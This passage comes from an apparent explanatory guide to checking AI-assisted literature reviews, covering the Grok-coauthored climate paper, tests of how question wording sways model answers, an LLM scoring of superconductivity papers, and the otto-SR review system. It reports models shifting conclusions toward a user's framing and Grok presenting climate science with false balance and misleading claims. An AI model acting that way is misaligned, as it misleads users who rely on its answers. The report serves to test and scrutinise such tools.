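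The journal offered little protection. It accepted the paper 12 days after submission. Science Feedback's *What is peer-review?* quotes the journal's stated aim of publishing contributions "which contradict the often very unilateral climate hypotheses of the IPCC" and identifies the journal's publisher as the Norwegian Climate Realists, a group that opposes mainstream climate science.

The human authors demanded that AFP retract its article. In a press release carried in Camp Constitution's *Scientists Demand Retraction of AFP Article, Challenge Critics to Public Debate*, they maintain that Grok drove the research and that many of the 47 sources are in line with the IPCC. They also dispute AFP's statement that Soon received more than a million dollars from the fossil fuel industry, saying his employer managed the money. They reject the request for prompts as a double standard, arguing that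 nobody asks human scientists to reveal their thoughts. But systematic reviewers have to disclose their search terms and eligibility criteria, and the instructions to Grok are the closest equivalent.

Grok's statements don't establish who did what. On 23 March its X account denied any role in the paper and called it "scientifically unsound". The human authors replied, in a press release that Grok 3 beta had drafted, that an older version of Grok had posted the denial. A chatbot can produce either claim on request, so only the record of the conversation would be good evidence.

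### Asking the question from both sides

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) warns that researchers who use AI tools in their own work run a similar risk, because stating an expectation or asking for supporting evidence can influence the result. Any reader can test for this by asking the same question in three ways.

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Does continuing antidepressants after remission prevent relapse of major depression, compared with stopping them? |
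| In favour | I'm fairly sure that continuing antidepressants after remission prevents relapse. Is that what the research shows? |
| Against | I doubt that continuing antidepressants after remission prevents relapse. Is that what the research shows? |

All three ask for a verdict. A question such as "Why don't antidepressants prevent relapse?" would be a poor test because it asks only for one side's reasons. The reader should start a new conversation each time, turn off any memory of earlier chats, and use the same tool on the same day. Each prompt should also ask for a verdict from a fixed list (lower risk, higher risk, no difference, or uncertain) and for all the studies behind it.

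The reader also needs to repeat each version of the question, because answers vary even when the wording doesn't. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of variation in eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models received abstracts of trials from Cochrane reviews and answered positive and negative forms of a question about each treatment, such as "How effective is X for Y?" and "How ineffective is X for Y?" Another model classified the direction of each answer. A model's two answers to the same positive question agreed 76.2% of the time, compared with 72.0% for its answers to the positive and negative forms.

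So the wording did matter, but most of the disagreement would have occurred anyway. A reader who asks a question in two ways and gets different answers will often be wrong to blame the wording. Some of the paired questions also differed in more than tone. For example, one pair asked whether any studies show that a treatment is good for a condition and whether any show that it is harmful, and the answer to both could be yes.

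The framing effect was larger in conversations. Over four turns, the simulated patient mentioned a friend's experience and then announced a decision. Agreement was 78.4% when the wording stayed the same and 70.7% when the two conversations were framed in opposite directions. The Grok paper also came out of a dialogue, but Yun and colleagues did not test conversations in which the user supplies new papers.

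An effect as small as their average is impossible to detect on a single question, because reliably telling 72.0% from 76.2% would take about 1,700 pairs of answers of each kind. But five runs of each version can reveal a large effect. If all five "in favour" runs conclude that the drugs prevent relapse and none of the five "against" runs does, chance alone would produce a split this clean, in either direction, about one time in 126. A split of four versus one is much weaker evidence, since chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five.

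Next, the reader compares the studies cited. The overlap between two answers can be measured as the number of studies they share divided by the total number of distinct studies they cite. If two neutral runs cite 15 studies each and share ten, the overlap is 10/20, or 50%. If an "in favour" run and an "against" run also cite 15 each but share only four, the overlap is 4/26, or about 15%. If this gap persists across the runs, the wording of the question has probably changed which studies the tool found or selected. The reader can then combine the two lists, give all the papers to the tool in a new conversation and ask the neutral question.

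A high overlap in citations doesn't rule out a framing effect. Yun and colleagues gave the models the same abstracts each time. Answers to oppositely framed questions overlapped in their citations almost as much as repeated answers to the same question, but their conclusions agreed less often. Readers therefore have to compare conclusions as well as reference lists. In ordinary use, the wording may influence both which papers the tool retrieves and how it interprets them, so the effects can add up.

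Models don't always move towards the user's view. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested three small open models on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution, with users who expressed different degrees of doubt. None responded by presenting the science as an open debate. When the user was strongly sceptical, Llama 3.1 8B used about three times as many phrases asserting the consensus on climate, but its rebuttals of vaccine myths became slightly weaker. When the user grew more sceptical over a five-turn conversation about climate, the model stated established facts less firmly but corrected myths more firmly. These measures mostly count phrases, and the models are far smaller than those in current research tools, but the results suggest that a test on one topic is a poor guide to another.

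*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) found that models answering health questions were most accurate when the question leaned towards the truth and least accurate when it leaned away from it. In a live dispute, the user doesn't know which slant is correct, so neutral wording is the safest to rely on, with slanted versions as a check.

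When a report comes from someone else, the reader should ask for the full conversation, including any papers that person supplied. If they won't share it, the reader can ask the same tool the question in neutral terms and see whether the conclusion is similar.

### When the answer should be one-sided

The opposite error is false balance, which *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one. It often comes from a wish to be fair, as when journalists give a fringe claim the same space as a well-supported finding so that the audience can decide.

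A couple of months after the climate paper, the climate scientist Andrew Dessler asked Grok whether climate change is an urgent threat to the planet. Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* reports that Grok gave the findings of US government agencies and then set them against the claims of people who play down the risks. When a reporter asked the same question, Grok answered that the urgency "depends on perspective, geography, and timeframe" and criticised extreme rhetoric on both sides. ChatGPT and Gemini both answered yes. Théo Alves Da Costa, an AI engineer who studies climate misinformation, told the reporter that Grok made misleading claims about 10% of the time and that no other major model did so.

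Some of Grok's answer was reasonable, because the question combines a scientific issue with a judgment about priorities. Researchers have established that human emissions are warming the planet. How quickly to cut those emissions, and how much to spend on adapting instead, also depends on costs and values, so a fair answer can present several positions. The error is to treat the cause of the warming as equally open. A reader can reduce the confusion by asking separately about the cause, the size of the effects and the best response.

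Counting the sides in an answer can't detect false balance. Suppose a user asks why humans are not responsible for global warming, and every statement in a tool's answer correctly explains that they are. DeepTRACE would score that answer as one-sided. Adding a sentence that credits solar cycles with most of the warming would improve the score but make the answer less accurate. The Grok paper might pass as two-sided, since it repeatedly describes the IPCC's position before rejecting it. The 0% for You.com's ARI mode could mean that the mode weighed the evidence well or that it presented every question as an even debate.

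A good synthesis gives each view the weight its evidence supports. It would reach a firm conclusion on the cause of recent warming and still explain what the solar hypothesis predicts, which studies support it, and why those studies don't outweigh the rest. It would report that the answer is uncertain for a treatment with a few small, conflicting trials, which many models tend not to do. The reader can check how many independent datasets support each side, what each side's strongest study found, and how the synthesis addresses that study. The number of papers is a poor measure of support because one group can write many of them.

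Running the three-version test on a settled question from the same field also helps. If the tool presents that question as open, or its answer changes with the user's opinion, its answer to the disputed question deserves little trust. The settled question should be one the public has hardly heard of, because developers may have trained their models specifically to handle famous controversies. Amirshahi and colleagues found that models resisted misinformation about COVID-19 better than about other health topics. A specialist can suggest a little-known question that researchers settled long ago.

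## A physics field with no agreed answer

A superconductor carries electric current without resistance, usually only at very low temperatures. Physicists have understood how this works in ordinary metals since 1957. Vibrations of the atoms draw electrons into pairs, and the pairs flow without losing energy. In 1986 two researchers discovered superconductivity in copper oxides called cuprates, some of which superconduct at temperatures as high as −140 °C. Vibrations alone can't account for this, and 40 years later physicists still disagree about what pairs the electrons.

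Bathinda (2026), in *40 years of cuprate high-Tc superconductors*, describes three main schools of thought on how electrons pair. One holds that fluctuations in the material's magnetism pair them, as vibrations do in ordinary metals. Another holds that electrons can pair even though they only repel one another, as long as the pairs take a suitable shape. The third follows the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued that a strong magnetic coupling called superexchange directly attracts electrons to neighbouring sites.

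Medical reviewers can pool trials because the trials estimate the same kind of effect. In this field, one paper measures electrical resistance, another reports how neutrons scatter off a crystal, and a third simulates electrons on a grid, so there is no common number to average. The obvious substitute is to count how many papers support each theory.

### From 179,538 papers to 5,446

Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, did such a count with AI. They collected 179,538 publications from 1950 to 2025 containing keywords related to superconductivity, and kept the most-cited tenth from each year, about 17,937 papers. GPT-5-mini then scored each paper's support for nine mechanisms from 0 ("not relevant") to 5 ("fully supportive"), using about 25 expert-labelled abstracts as examples. The analysis uses only the 5,446 papers that scored above zero for at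 least one mechanism, which are 3% of the original collection.

Selecting by citations within each year stops old papers from crowding out new ones. But null results and failed replications seldom attract many citations, and a small research community has fewer people to cite its work. If the less-cited papers favour different mechanisms, this analysis can't show it. Scoring a random sample of the 161,601 discarded papers would reveal any such difference, much like the audits of exclusions described earlier.

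The second cut removed 12,491 papers that scored zero on every mechanism. Many of these, such as papers on superconducting magnets, probably have nothing to do with the dispute. Others may report a measurement that rules out a theory without naming the theory in the abstract. The scale also has no negative values, so a paper that refutes a mechanism can't lower that mechanism's total and may score zero and drop out.

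The list of mechanisms matters as much as the choice of papers. Software grouped the abstracts by similarity, and experts then merged and refined the groups until they had nine. These include electron–phonon coupling (the vibrations that explain ordinary metals), antiferromagnetic fluctuations, "pure electron correlation" and spin liquids. A paper on superexchange could plausibly fit any of the last three, so support for Anderson's school might be split among several totals, while a school with its own category keeps all of its support together.

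Antiferromagnetic fluctuations, electron–phonon coupling and pure electron correlation received the most scores above zero. The average paper supported 1.8 mechanisms. Electron–phonon coupling ranks high partly because the collection covers all superconductors, including ordinary metals. Cheng and colleagues recognise that such totals can mislead because cuprates dominate the collection, and also analyse each family of materials separately.

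### How the weighting changes the winner

Cheng and colleagues also calculated a weighted version, in which a paper's support for a mechanism becomes

O* = Z × O × C × (1/N) × Σ e^(−α(T − tⱼ))

Here O is the original score, C is the paper's number of citations and N is the number of techniques it uses. The year technique j was introduced is tⱼ, T is 2026 and α determines how fast the weight falls with the technique's age. They set α to 0.05, which halves the weight every 14 years. Z is a normalising constant that cancels out when you compare two papers.

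Suppose paper A scores 3 for antiferromagnetic fluctuations, has 1,000 citations and uses a technique from 1990. Paper B scores 5 for charge density waves (a regular pattern in electron density), has 100 citations and uses a technique from 2010. Leaving out Z, A's weighted score is 3 × 1,000 × e^(−0.05 × 36), or 496, and B's is 5 × 100 × e^(−0.05 × 16), or 225. A outweighs B by about 2.2 to 1, although B supports its mechanism more strongly and uses the newer technique.

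| Weighting | Paper A | Paper B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 3 | 5 | B, 1.7 to 1 |
| Score × citations | 3,000 | 500 | A, 6 to 1 |
| Full formula, α = 0.05 | 496 | 225 | A, 2.2 to 1 |
| Full formula, α = 0.10 | 82 | 101 | B, 1.2 to 1 |
| α = 0.05, logarithm of citations | 1.5 | 4.5 | B, 3 to 1 |

The order reverses once α exceeds about 0.09. There is no physical reason to prefer 0.05 to 0.10, and many people who study citations would take the logarithm of citation counts so that a few famous papers don't dominate. Equal weighting isn't neutral either, because it counts a landmark experiment the same as a routine one. If the leading mechanism changes with the weighting, the ranking depends as much on the choice of formula as on the state of the field.

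Cheng and colleagues weight techniques for a sensible reason. They want the more discriminating methods to count for more, because common but indirect ones can otherwise overwhelm them. But they base the weight on the year a technique was introduced, which is a poor measure of how well it discriminates. They describe neutron scattering as one of the more discriminating probes, yet it dates from the 1940s. With α at 0.05, a technique from 1950 gets about a twelfth of the weight of one from 2000.

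Averaging over techniques can also lower a paper's weight when its evidence gets stronger. A paper that uses only a technique from 2010 has a factor of 0.45. If the same team also confirms its result with a technique from 1950, the factor drops to 0.24, even though the finding is now more credible.

The formula's use of citations also has problems. Papers already had to be highly cited to get into the collection, and one from 1990 has had far longer to accumulate citations than one from 2020. The technique factor doesn't correct for a paper's age, because it depends on the age of the method. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a citation supports the cited work, criticises it or only mentions it for context.

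The reweighting raised support for charge density waves in cuprates and for ferromagnetic fluctuations in heavy-fermion materials, another family of unconventional superconductors. For elemental superconductors, which are pure metals such as mercury, it shifted some support from electron–phonon coupling to other mechanisms. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this could reveal emerging reinterpretations, but a more likely explanation is that the formula penalises the old techniques physicists used to settle the question decades ago. Pure metals are the closest this field has to a test with a known answer, and the reweighting made their result worse.

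### Why a majority of studies can be wrong

Adding up support across papers, with or without weights, is a form of vote counting, which means deciding a question by the number of studies on each side. In medicine, usually only a statistically significant result counts as a vote for a treatment, so a count can miss a real effect that pooling detects, as happened with the three non-significant trials described earlier.

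Suppose a treatment has a true effect of 0.20 and every study estimates it with a standard error of 0.20. An estimate must be at least 1.96 × 0.20, or 0.39, to be statistically significant, and only about 17% of studies will reach that threshold. Statisticians call this percentage the study's power. The table compares a vote count with a pooled analysis of the same studies.

| Number of studies | Chance that most are significant | Chance that the pooled result is significant |
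|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | 61% |
| 20 | About 0.01% | 99% |

Here, a vote count becomes almost certain to miss the effect as studies accumulate, because each study is more likely than not to miss it. Normally, more data should bring reviewers closer to the truth. In a typical set of 20 studies, three or four would find a benefit and 16 or 17 would not. An AI synthesis that reports "most studies found no significant effect" would describe the studies accurately but mislead readers about the treatment.

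Physics papers seldom provide votes of this kind, but many have a similar weakness. The most common experiments in the superconductivity collection measure electrical and magnetic properties, and Cheng and colleagues note that several competing mechanisms can often explain the results. Suppose 40 teams each report a resistance curve that theories X and Y predict equally well, and all 40 prefer X. A 41st team then gets a result that is 20 times as likely if Y is true. Counting papers favours X by 40 to 1, but the evidence favours Y by 20 to 1 because the other 40 results fit both theories equally well.

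A language model that scores papers by what their abstracts support will record 40 endorsements of X. To do better, it would have to determine what each theory predicted and whether the experiment could have come out differently. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't fully separate factual findings from authors' interpretations.

### Stable scores and correct scores

Cheng and colleagues checked whether the scores depended on the set-up by repeatedly scoring 50 papers drawn at random from the 17,937. They reworded the abstracts and the examples in the prompt, varied the randomness of the model's output, and compared five OpenAI models (GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and GPT-5.4). The ranking of the mechanisms and the overall distribution of scores changed little, though switching models made the most difference.

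Fifty papers is a small sample for this purpose. About 30% of the 17,937 papers had a score above zero, so a random 50 should include about 15. At 1.8 mechanisms for each of those, a run would produce roughly 27 positive scores and more than 420 zeros. That is enough to check that the models mostly give irrelevant papers zeros, but rarely supported mechanisms such as plasmon fluctuations may hardly have appeared in the sample. Two models can also produce the same distribution of scores while disagreeing on individual papers, for example if one gives the first paper a 4 and the second a 1, and the other does the reverse.

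Even perfect agreement would show only that the method is repeatable. Many abstracts open with a sentence about why the subject matters, for example that antiferromagnetic fluctuations may explain superconductivity, and then report a measurement with little bearing on that question. If every model gives such a paper a 3, the scores are consistent but wrong. The tools in the Spanish plume test made a similar mistake when they classed most passing mentions as substantial. Models from one company are especially likely to share errors because they may share training data and methods. Adding models from other companies would make the test more informative, though they could still make the same mistakes.

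Cheng and colleagues argue that the scores are meaningful because many of the patterns match what specialists already know. For instance, the papers that support antiferromagnetic fluctuations often rely on neutron scattering. This is somewhat reassuring, but the models were almost certainly trained on a lot of writing about superconductivity, and they could fill in a vague abstract based on which theories are popular. The scores would then match conventional wisdom whether or not the papers support it.

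A better test would have physicists from rival schools score a few hundred of the same papers without seeing the AI's scores. Their disagreements would also help show how much precision to read into those scores. If two specialists often differ by two points on the same abstract, a model's score of 3 is less precise than it seems, even if the model gives it consistently.

### Specialists grade AI answers

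Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues had specialists judge AI systems' answers directly in *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (2025; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026). A panel of 12 experts on cuprates wrote 67 questions, some with a widely accepted answer and others still in dispute. Six systems answered them in December 2024. Nine of the experts, each taking some of the questions, graded the text of the answers on balance, comprehensiveness, succinctness and supporting evidence. They gave grades of bad (0), OK (1) or good (2) without knowing which system had written each answer.

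Four of the systems searched the web: ChatGPT with GPT-4o, Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini Advanced 1.5 Pro. The other two, NotebookLM and a custom system, answered from 1,726 experimental papers. To build that collection, the team took the references of 15 review articles that the experts had recommended, added 28 newer papers and used a language model to remove 1,553 theoretical ones.

The table shows how these two systems compared with the four web-based tools, counting only differences with a p-value below 0.05.

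| System | Balance | Comprehensiveness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | Better than all four | Better than all four | Better than all four |
| Custom system | Better than two | No clear difference | Better than one, worse than three |

The last entry follows from the published p-values. Every system received the same number of grades, and NotebookLM's lead on evidence was far clearer over the custom system (p = 0.0000002) than over ChatGPT, Perplexity or Gemini (p = 0.01 to 0.04). The custom system therefore almost certainly scored below those three.

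The results support a weaker claim than Guo and colleagues' conclusion that grounding answers in the experimental literature definitively improved them. Two systems with the same papers performed very differently, so the papers can't be the whole explanation. The team also didn't run any system both with and without the papers. They attribute the custom system's weaker text to its simple method of retrieving passages. NotebookLM also had instructions to summarise the major perspectives and prefer experimental results, which would help on two of the criteria even with ordinary sources.

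Access probably helped as well. Only 765 of the 1,726 papers were freely available, and the team obtained the other 961 from publishers. The web-based tools may have been unable to read more than half of the curated collection, much as the Spanish plume tools were before the library login. Still, *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions* (Venugopalan and Kim, 2026) reports that the web-based tools tended to mix established theories with highly speculative ones. Selecting the papers had a clear benefit here, because a tool restricted to vetted experimental papers has fewer chances to do that.

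Curating the papers didn't fix the deeper problems. One question asked for the evidence that cuprates have a quantum critical point, a change of state at absolute zero as the material's composition varies. The experts listed ten lines of evidence, and the best answers covered only a few. The collection included papers on the others, but the systems overlooked them because those papers didn't explicitly mention quantum critical points.

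Asking for several perspectives also had a drawback. When the experts asked about the symmetry of the electron pairs, NotebookLM correctly answered that most evidence supports a shape called d-wave. It then presented another shape, s-wave, as a possibility in some cuprates, citing early experiments that later papers in the same collection had overturned. It also cited neutron scattering as evidence, though that technique doesn't measure pair symmetry and none of the references mentioned it. Even an unresolved field has some settled questions, and an instruction to show every side can make them look open. A reader can guard against this by asking when each side's latest evidence appeared and whether anyone has since refuted it.

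All six systems are now out of date. While the team was writing the paper, some of the experts noticed that newer models handled text better, but the team's broader impression was that these models still couldn't retrieve the right graphs. This matters because, in this field, a graph may show more than its authors discuss. For the size of a vortex, a tiny whirlpool of current in a superconductor, the experts wanted an image from a 2002 paper showing a surprisingly wide halo. Neither of the two systems that could show images found it.

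### Mapping the dispute

Cheng and colleagues say their method can't settle the physics. They write that frequency and visibility in the literature don't establish scientific truth, which requires theory and experiment, and that a mechanism isn't necessarily wrong because there are few papers on it. They also report that complete consensus would be hard to reach even among themselves. Their results show which mechanisms physicists have favoured in highly cited papers, for which materials, and when, but don't resolve the dispute in any of the four senses of "resolved" set out earlier.

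A map like this can be useful even if it doesn't identify a winning theory. It shows, for example, that support for antiferromagnetic fluctuations rose quickly after the discovery of cuprates, while interest in spin liquids has declined in recent decades. The analysis by material also raises the possibility that some of the disagreement is only apparent, because different families of materials may have different mechanisms. But a newcomer needs to know why people hold each view, and scores can't show that. Bathinda's essay gives more of those reasons.

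| School | In its favour | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic fluctuations | Superconductivity appears where magnetism weakens, in cuprates and in other families | The fluctuations come from the same electrons that pair up, so pairing should weaken them |
| Pairing through repulsion | It produces the d-wave shape | The clear explanation works only for weak repulsion, and in cuprates the repulsion isn't weak |
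| Superexchange | A 2022 experiment found more pairs where the coupling should be stronger | It is hard to extend to other families |

A vote count would lose what the 2022 experiment found, because it would record only one paper with four years of citations. Shane O'Mahony and colleagues used a cuprate whose crystal structure ripples slightly, so the energy needed to move a charge between copper and oxygen varies from place to place. Superexchange should be stronger where that energy is lower. The team measured the energy and the density of electron pairs across the ripples and found more pairs where the energy was lower, by roughly the amount a computer model had predicted. Bathinda calls the experiment an important step but leaves open whether physicists will accept it as the solution, partly because superexchange doesn't obviously explain the other unconventional superconductors.

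A reader who wants a map of the field from an AI tool can ask for each school's central claim, the best experiment supporting it, the strongest objection to it and a result that would make its supporters give it up. The last is the most useful because it shows which experiments can distinguish between the theories. The reader can then ask a physicist from each school whether the map describes their position fairly. This check doesn't work for a verdict on which school is right, because one school's agreement would show only that the verdict favours it.

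## When an AI contradicts the published review

Physicists had no agreed answer about cuprates to compare the AI's scores with. Medical questions often have a Cochrane review, and an AI system can now repeat much of the work behind one and get a different result.

One such system is otto-SR, a chain of language models that Christian Cao, then a medical student at the University of Toronto, and colleagues first described in June 2025. According to the latest version of their preprint, *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, otto-SR repeated and updated the primary analyses of 12 Cochrane reviews. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the originals. The new analyses changed the statistical significance of results in three reviews, with two becoming significant and one no longer significant.

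### What the software did and what people did

otto-SR starts from a file of citations that someone has already collected from databases. otto-SR's *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, an unsigned summary of the first version, names the models that do the rest. Gemini 2.0 Flash converts each PDF into structured text, GPT-4.1 screens the abstracts and full papers, and o3-mini-high extracts the data. All three models have since had several successors.

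Cao and colleagues tested the workflow in four phases. In the first two, graduate-level researchers did the same task for comparison. The table also gives specificity, the share of ineligible records that a screener rejects.

| Phase | Material | Reference standard | otto-SR | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 32,357 citations from 5 reviews | Original reviewers' decisions after full-text screening | Recall 96.7%, specificity 97.9% | Recall 81.7%, specificity 98.1% |
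| Extraction | 4,495 data points from 7 reviews | Original data after blinded adjudication | 93.1% accurate | 79.7% accurate |
| Risk of bias | 345 studies from 12 reviews | Original ratings after blinded adjudication | Agreement of 0.74 to 0.98 | No comparison group |
| Repeat and update | 146,276 citations for 12 Cochrane reviews | Original reviews, with two people checking every discrepancy | 114 eligible studies | 64 in the original reviews |

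The first version made bolder claims. Its abstract, which Price (2025) reproduces in *Research Article (preprint)*, describes a workflow that runs from the initial search to the analysis and can "autonomously conduct and update systematic reviews with superhuman performance". A conference abstract by Cao from May 2026 still uses "superhuman". In the latest version, Cao and colleagues claim only "high performance" on three tasks. They have added the risk-of-bias phase and state that two people verified otto-SR's screening and extraction for the meta-analyses. The screening and extraction scores haven't changed.

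Verifying the output may have taken a lot of work. If otto-SR's specificity in the last phase was again 97.9%, it would have kept about 3,000 ineligible records along with the 114 eligible studies. It may have been much more selective on these reviews, but either way, the software and the people who checked its output together identified the 114 studies.

The latest abstract also omits an earlier claim that otto-SR had done 12 work-years of reviewing in two days. *Why can't Epidemiology be automated (yet)?* (2025) notes that this figure assumes one year per review. *meta-pipe* (2026), which describes a rival system, puts a traditional review at about 1,100 person-hours. At that rate, 12 reviews would take about seven working years, and some of that time goes to tasks otto-SR doesn't do.

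Justin Clark of Bond University made a similar objection in a June 2025 *Nature* news story, which Price (2025) excerpts. Clark was excited by the preprint until he saw that "it only does two of the big tasks of a review". By his account, otto-SR did not design the review, search for studies, assess their risk of bias, analyse the data or write up the results. The revision addresses the point about risk of bias, and its narrower description of the system is consistent with the rest of his criticism. Clark expected software to add new studies to existing reviews automatically within a couple of years, but he thought a system that can produce a review from scratch would take longer.

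### How accurate are human reviewers?

The first version describes the comparison group as people working in pairs, and a recall of 81.7% is low for pairs. Sanghera and colleagues cited earlier estimates of 87% for one person and 97% for two. If the two people in each pair in the otto-SR test had worked independently and kept every record that either wanted, each would have had to miss 43% of the eligible studies for the pair to miss 18%.

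Part of the explanation may be how strict the screeners were. Elicit, which sells a competing product, reports a recall of 98% for pairs of people screening full texts, but a specificity of only 69%. The human screeners in the otto-SR test rejected 98.1% of the ineligible records. Those records came from whole searches, which include many obviously irrelevant papers, so the two specificities aren't directly comparable. Still, screeners who keep more doubtful papers will usually miss fewer eligible ones, so a recall figure means little without the corresponding specificity.

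In the screening phase, a decision counted as correct if it matched the original reviewers' decision, so the 81.7% measures how well the new screeners reproduced the original reviewers' judgments. If the eligibility criteria were vague, the new screeners could be marked wrong for a reasonable reading that differed from the original one.

The same rule also worked against otto-SR when it kept an eligible study that the original reviewers had overlooked, because the study counted as a false alarm. A specificity of 97.9% on 32,357 citations means that otto-SR kept up to about 680 citations the reviewers had excluded, and some of those exclusions may have been mistakes. Otto-SR reproduced the original decisions better than graduate-level researchers did in this phase, but that can't show that it screened better than the original reviewers.

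For extraction, Cao and colleagues had adjudicators correct the original data before scoring anyone, which is fairer because either side can turn out to be wrong. The human score of 79.7% is still hard to generalise, since it depends on what the researchers had to extract. Copying a trial's country from the first page is easier than working out a standard deviation from a graph. *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3* describes this problem in earlier tests of AI extraction, many of which covered only a few variables or a field where extraction can be relatively simple.

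### Errors that both sides share

In the last phase, two people reviewed every discrepancy between otto-SR and the published reviews. Checking only the discrepancies, which medical statisticians call discrepant analysis, saves a lot of time because most decisions agree. But it misses cases where the AI and the original reviewers made the same mistake.

Suppose an AI and a review team each extract the same 1,000 numbers, and adjudicators who never make mistakes check only the disagreements.

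| Outcome | Numbers | Checked? |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 830 | No |
| Only the AI right | 80 | Yes |
| Only the reviewers right | 50 | Yes |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 10 | Yes |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 30 | No |

The AI is right 910 times and the reviewers 880 times. The adjudicators never see the 30 errors that both made, so they count those answers as correct and report scores of 940 and 910. The difference between the scores is accurate, but the AI's score leaves out a third of its errors.

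If a new researcher extracts one of those 30 numbers correctly, the answer counts as wrong because it differs from the reference standard. This could explain some of the human researchers' 20% error rate if the adjudicators in the extraction phase looked only at disagreements between otto-SR and the original reviews, but not if they checked every value.

The AI and the reviewers could plausibly make the same error. A trial report may label standard errors as standard deviations, and anyone who trusts the label will copy the mistake. In screening, both may reject a trial because its abstract doesn't mention the relevant outcome. Checking a random sample of the agreements as well can help catch these errors. In the invented case, a sample of 100 of the 860 agreements would have about a 97% chance of including at least one shared error.

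This also limits what Cao and colleagues' figure for wrongly excluded studies can show. They report a median of 0 per review, with the middle half of the reviews between 0 and 0.25. If they calculated the quartiles in the usual way, three of the 12 reviews had at least one study that otto-SR wrongly excluded. The count includes only mistakes that someone noticed, so it would miss an eligible study that both otto-SR and the original authors rejected.

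The choice of statistic is a further problem in the risk-of-bias phase. Cao and colleagues report an agreement of 0.98 for RoB 2, although experienced reviewers using the same tool reached a kappa of only 0.16 in the study that Sahu cited. The two numbers are on different scales because Cao and colleagues used Gwet's AC2, which tends to be much higher than kappa when most ratings fall in one category. In Lai and colleagues' first run with o3-mini-high, the model agreed with Cochrane on 73% of judgments. From the same counts, kappa is 0.32 and Gwet's measure is 0.56.

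That can't fully explain a score as high as 0.98. The adjudicated reference standard may have removed many of the original reviewers' mistakes, or the trials may have been easy to rate. Other evidence is less favourable. The AI Search Evidence Wiki, which collects studies of AI-assisted searching and reviewing, concludes that general-purpose language models have not shown enough agreement to judge risk of bias on their own.

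### Where the additional studies came from

otto-SR could have found more studies than the original authors for several reasons, and only some of them involve a human mistake. A review that searched the databases in 2022 can't include a trial from 2024, and otto-SR was updating the reviews as well as repeating them. A reader can usually work out the reason for each additional study from its publication date and the original review. Cochrane reviews give the date of their search and list the main studies they excluded, with reasons.

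| What the reader finds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The study came out after the original search | The review is out of date |
| The study is older, but the original search didn't retrieve it | The search missed it |
| The search retrieved it, and the review gives no reason for leaving it out | The screeners may have overlooked it |
| The review lists it as excluded, with a reason | The AI read the criteria differently |
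| It is another report of a trial already in the review | The AI counted the trial twice |

If the AI read the inclusion criteria differently, the original authors usually have the stronger claim, because they wrote the criteria and knew what they were for. But they may have applied them inconsistently. To decide, two specialists can read the disputed study without knowing who included it. They should also look at a few studies that the original review included, since an interpretation of the criteria that excludes the disputed study might exclude some of those too.

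The first version of the preprint mostly blamed the original authors. It reported a median of two eligible studies per review that they had "likely missed", with the middle half of the reviews between 1 and 6.5. By the usual method for quartiles, this means at least 39 studies in total, with eight or more in each of at least three reviews. The first version therefore probably classed most of the latest version's additional studies as missed. The latest abstract drops that label and compares only the totals, which is safer because the work both repeated and updated the reviews.

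The number of additional studies is also slightly uncertain. If otto-SR kept all 64 original studies, its total of 114 means it added 50. But another summary page from June 2025, also titled *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, reports that otto-SR identified all 64 originals and 54 additional studies, which would make 118. With 54 additional studies, the total would be 114 if otto-SR had dropped four of the originals.

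The original authors may well have missed some eligible studies, as other reviewers did in the irritable bowel meta-analyses described earlier. But those reviewers also included ineligible trials, and a longer list of studies is better only if the added studies meet the criteria.

### How little it takes to become significant

In three of the 12 reviews, the result crossed the threshold for statistical significance, two in one direction and one in the other. A result can cross that threshold when the evidence has barely changed, so these changes don't necessarily mean that otto-SR overturned a quarter of the conclusions.

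Suppose a published review finds an average benefit of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.105. An AI then finds one small trial that the review missed, with an effect of 0.30 and a standard error of 0.30. The second pair of rows shows a different invented review, in which the AI corrects several extraction errors.

| Analysis | Pooled effect | 95% interval | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review, as published | 0.20 | −0.01 to 0.41 | No |
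| First review, with the missed trial | 0.21 | 0.02 to 0.41 | Yes |
| Second review, as published | 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.70 | Yes |
| Second review, with errors corrected | 0.20 | 0.02 to 0.38 | Yes |

In the first review, the p-value falls from 0.057 to 0.033, so the result becomes significant, but the estimate hardly changes and a doctor would have no reason to treat patients differently. In the second, the benefit falls by more than half, which could well change treatment, but a count of changes in significance would not include it.

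An update will also tend to produce new significant results when a treatment has a real effect. Going from 64 studies to 114 of similar size narrows a confidence interval by about 25%, which is enough to make many borderline results significant. If the original review described such a result as uncertain, that description was correct given the smaller amount of evidence available.

A review's conclusion also depends on the certainty of the evidence, the size of the benefit and the harms, so a new p-value doesn't by itself overturn it. Cao and colleagues seem to have recognised part of this. The first version of their paper reported "newly statistically significant conclusions" in two reviews, while the latest refers to effect estimates.

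The rate of change is not unusual either, since human corrections also reversed the significance of a quarter of the irritable bowel meta-analyses. Otto-SR's three changes in only 12 reviews are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 5% to 57%.

A reader can check whether an AI has refuted a published review or only updated it by recalculating the result in two stages. The first stage corrects any extraction errors and adds studies that the review missed but that were available at the time of its search. If the result changes substantially, the original review was flawed. The second stage adds later studies. If the result changes only at this stage, the review was sound when it was written. Adding disputed studies last shows whether the new conclusion depends on a looser reading of the inclusion criteria.

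### Why another test favoured the humans

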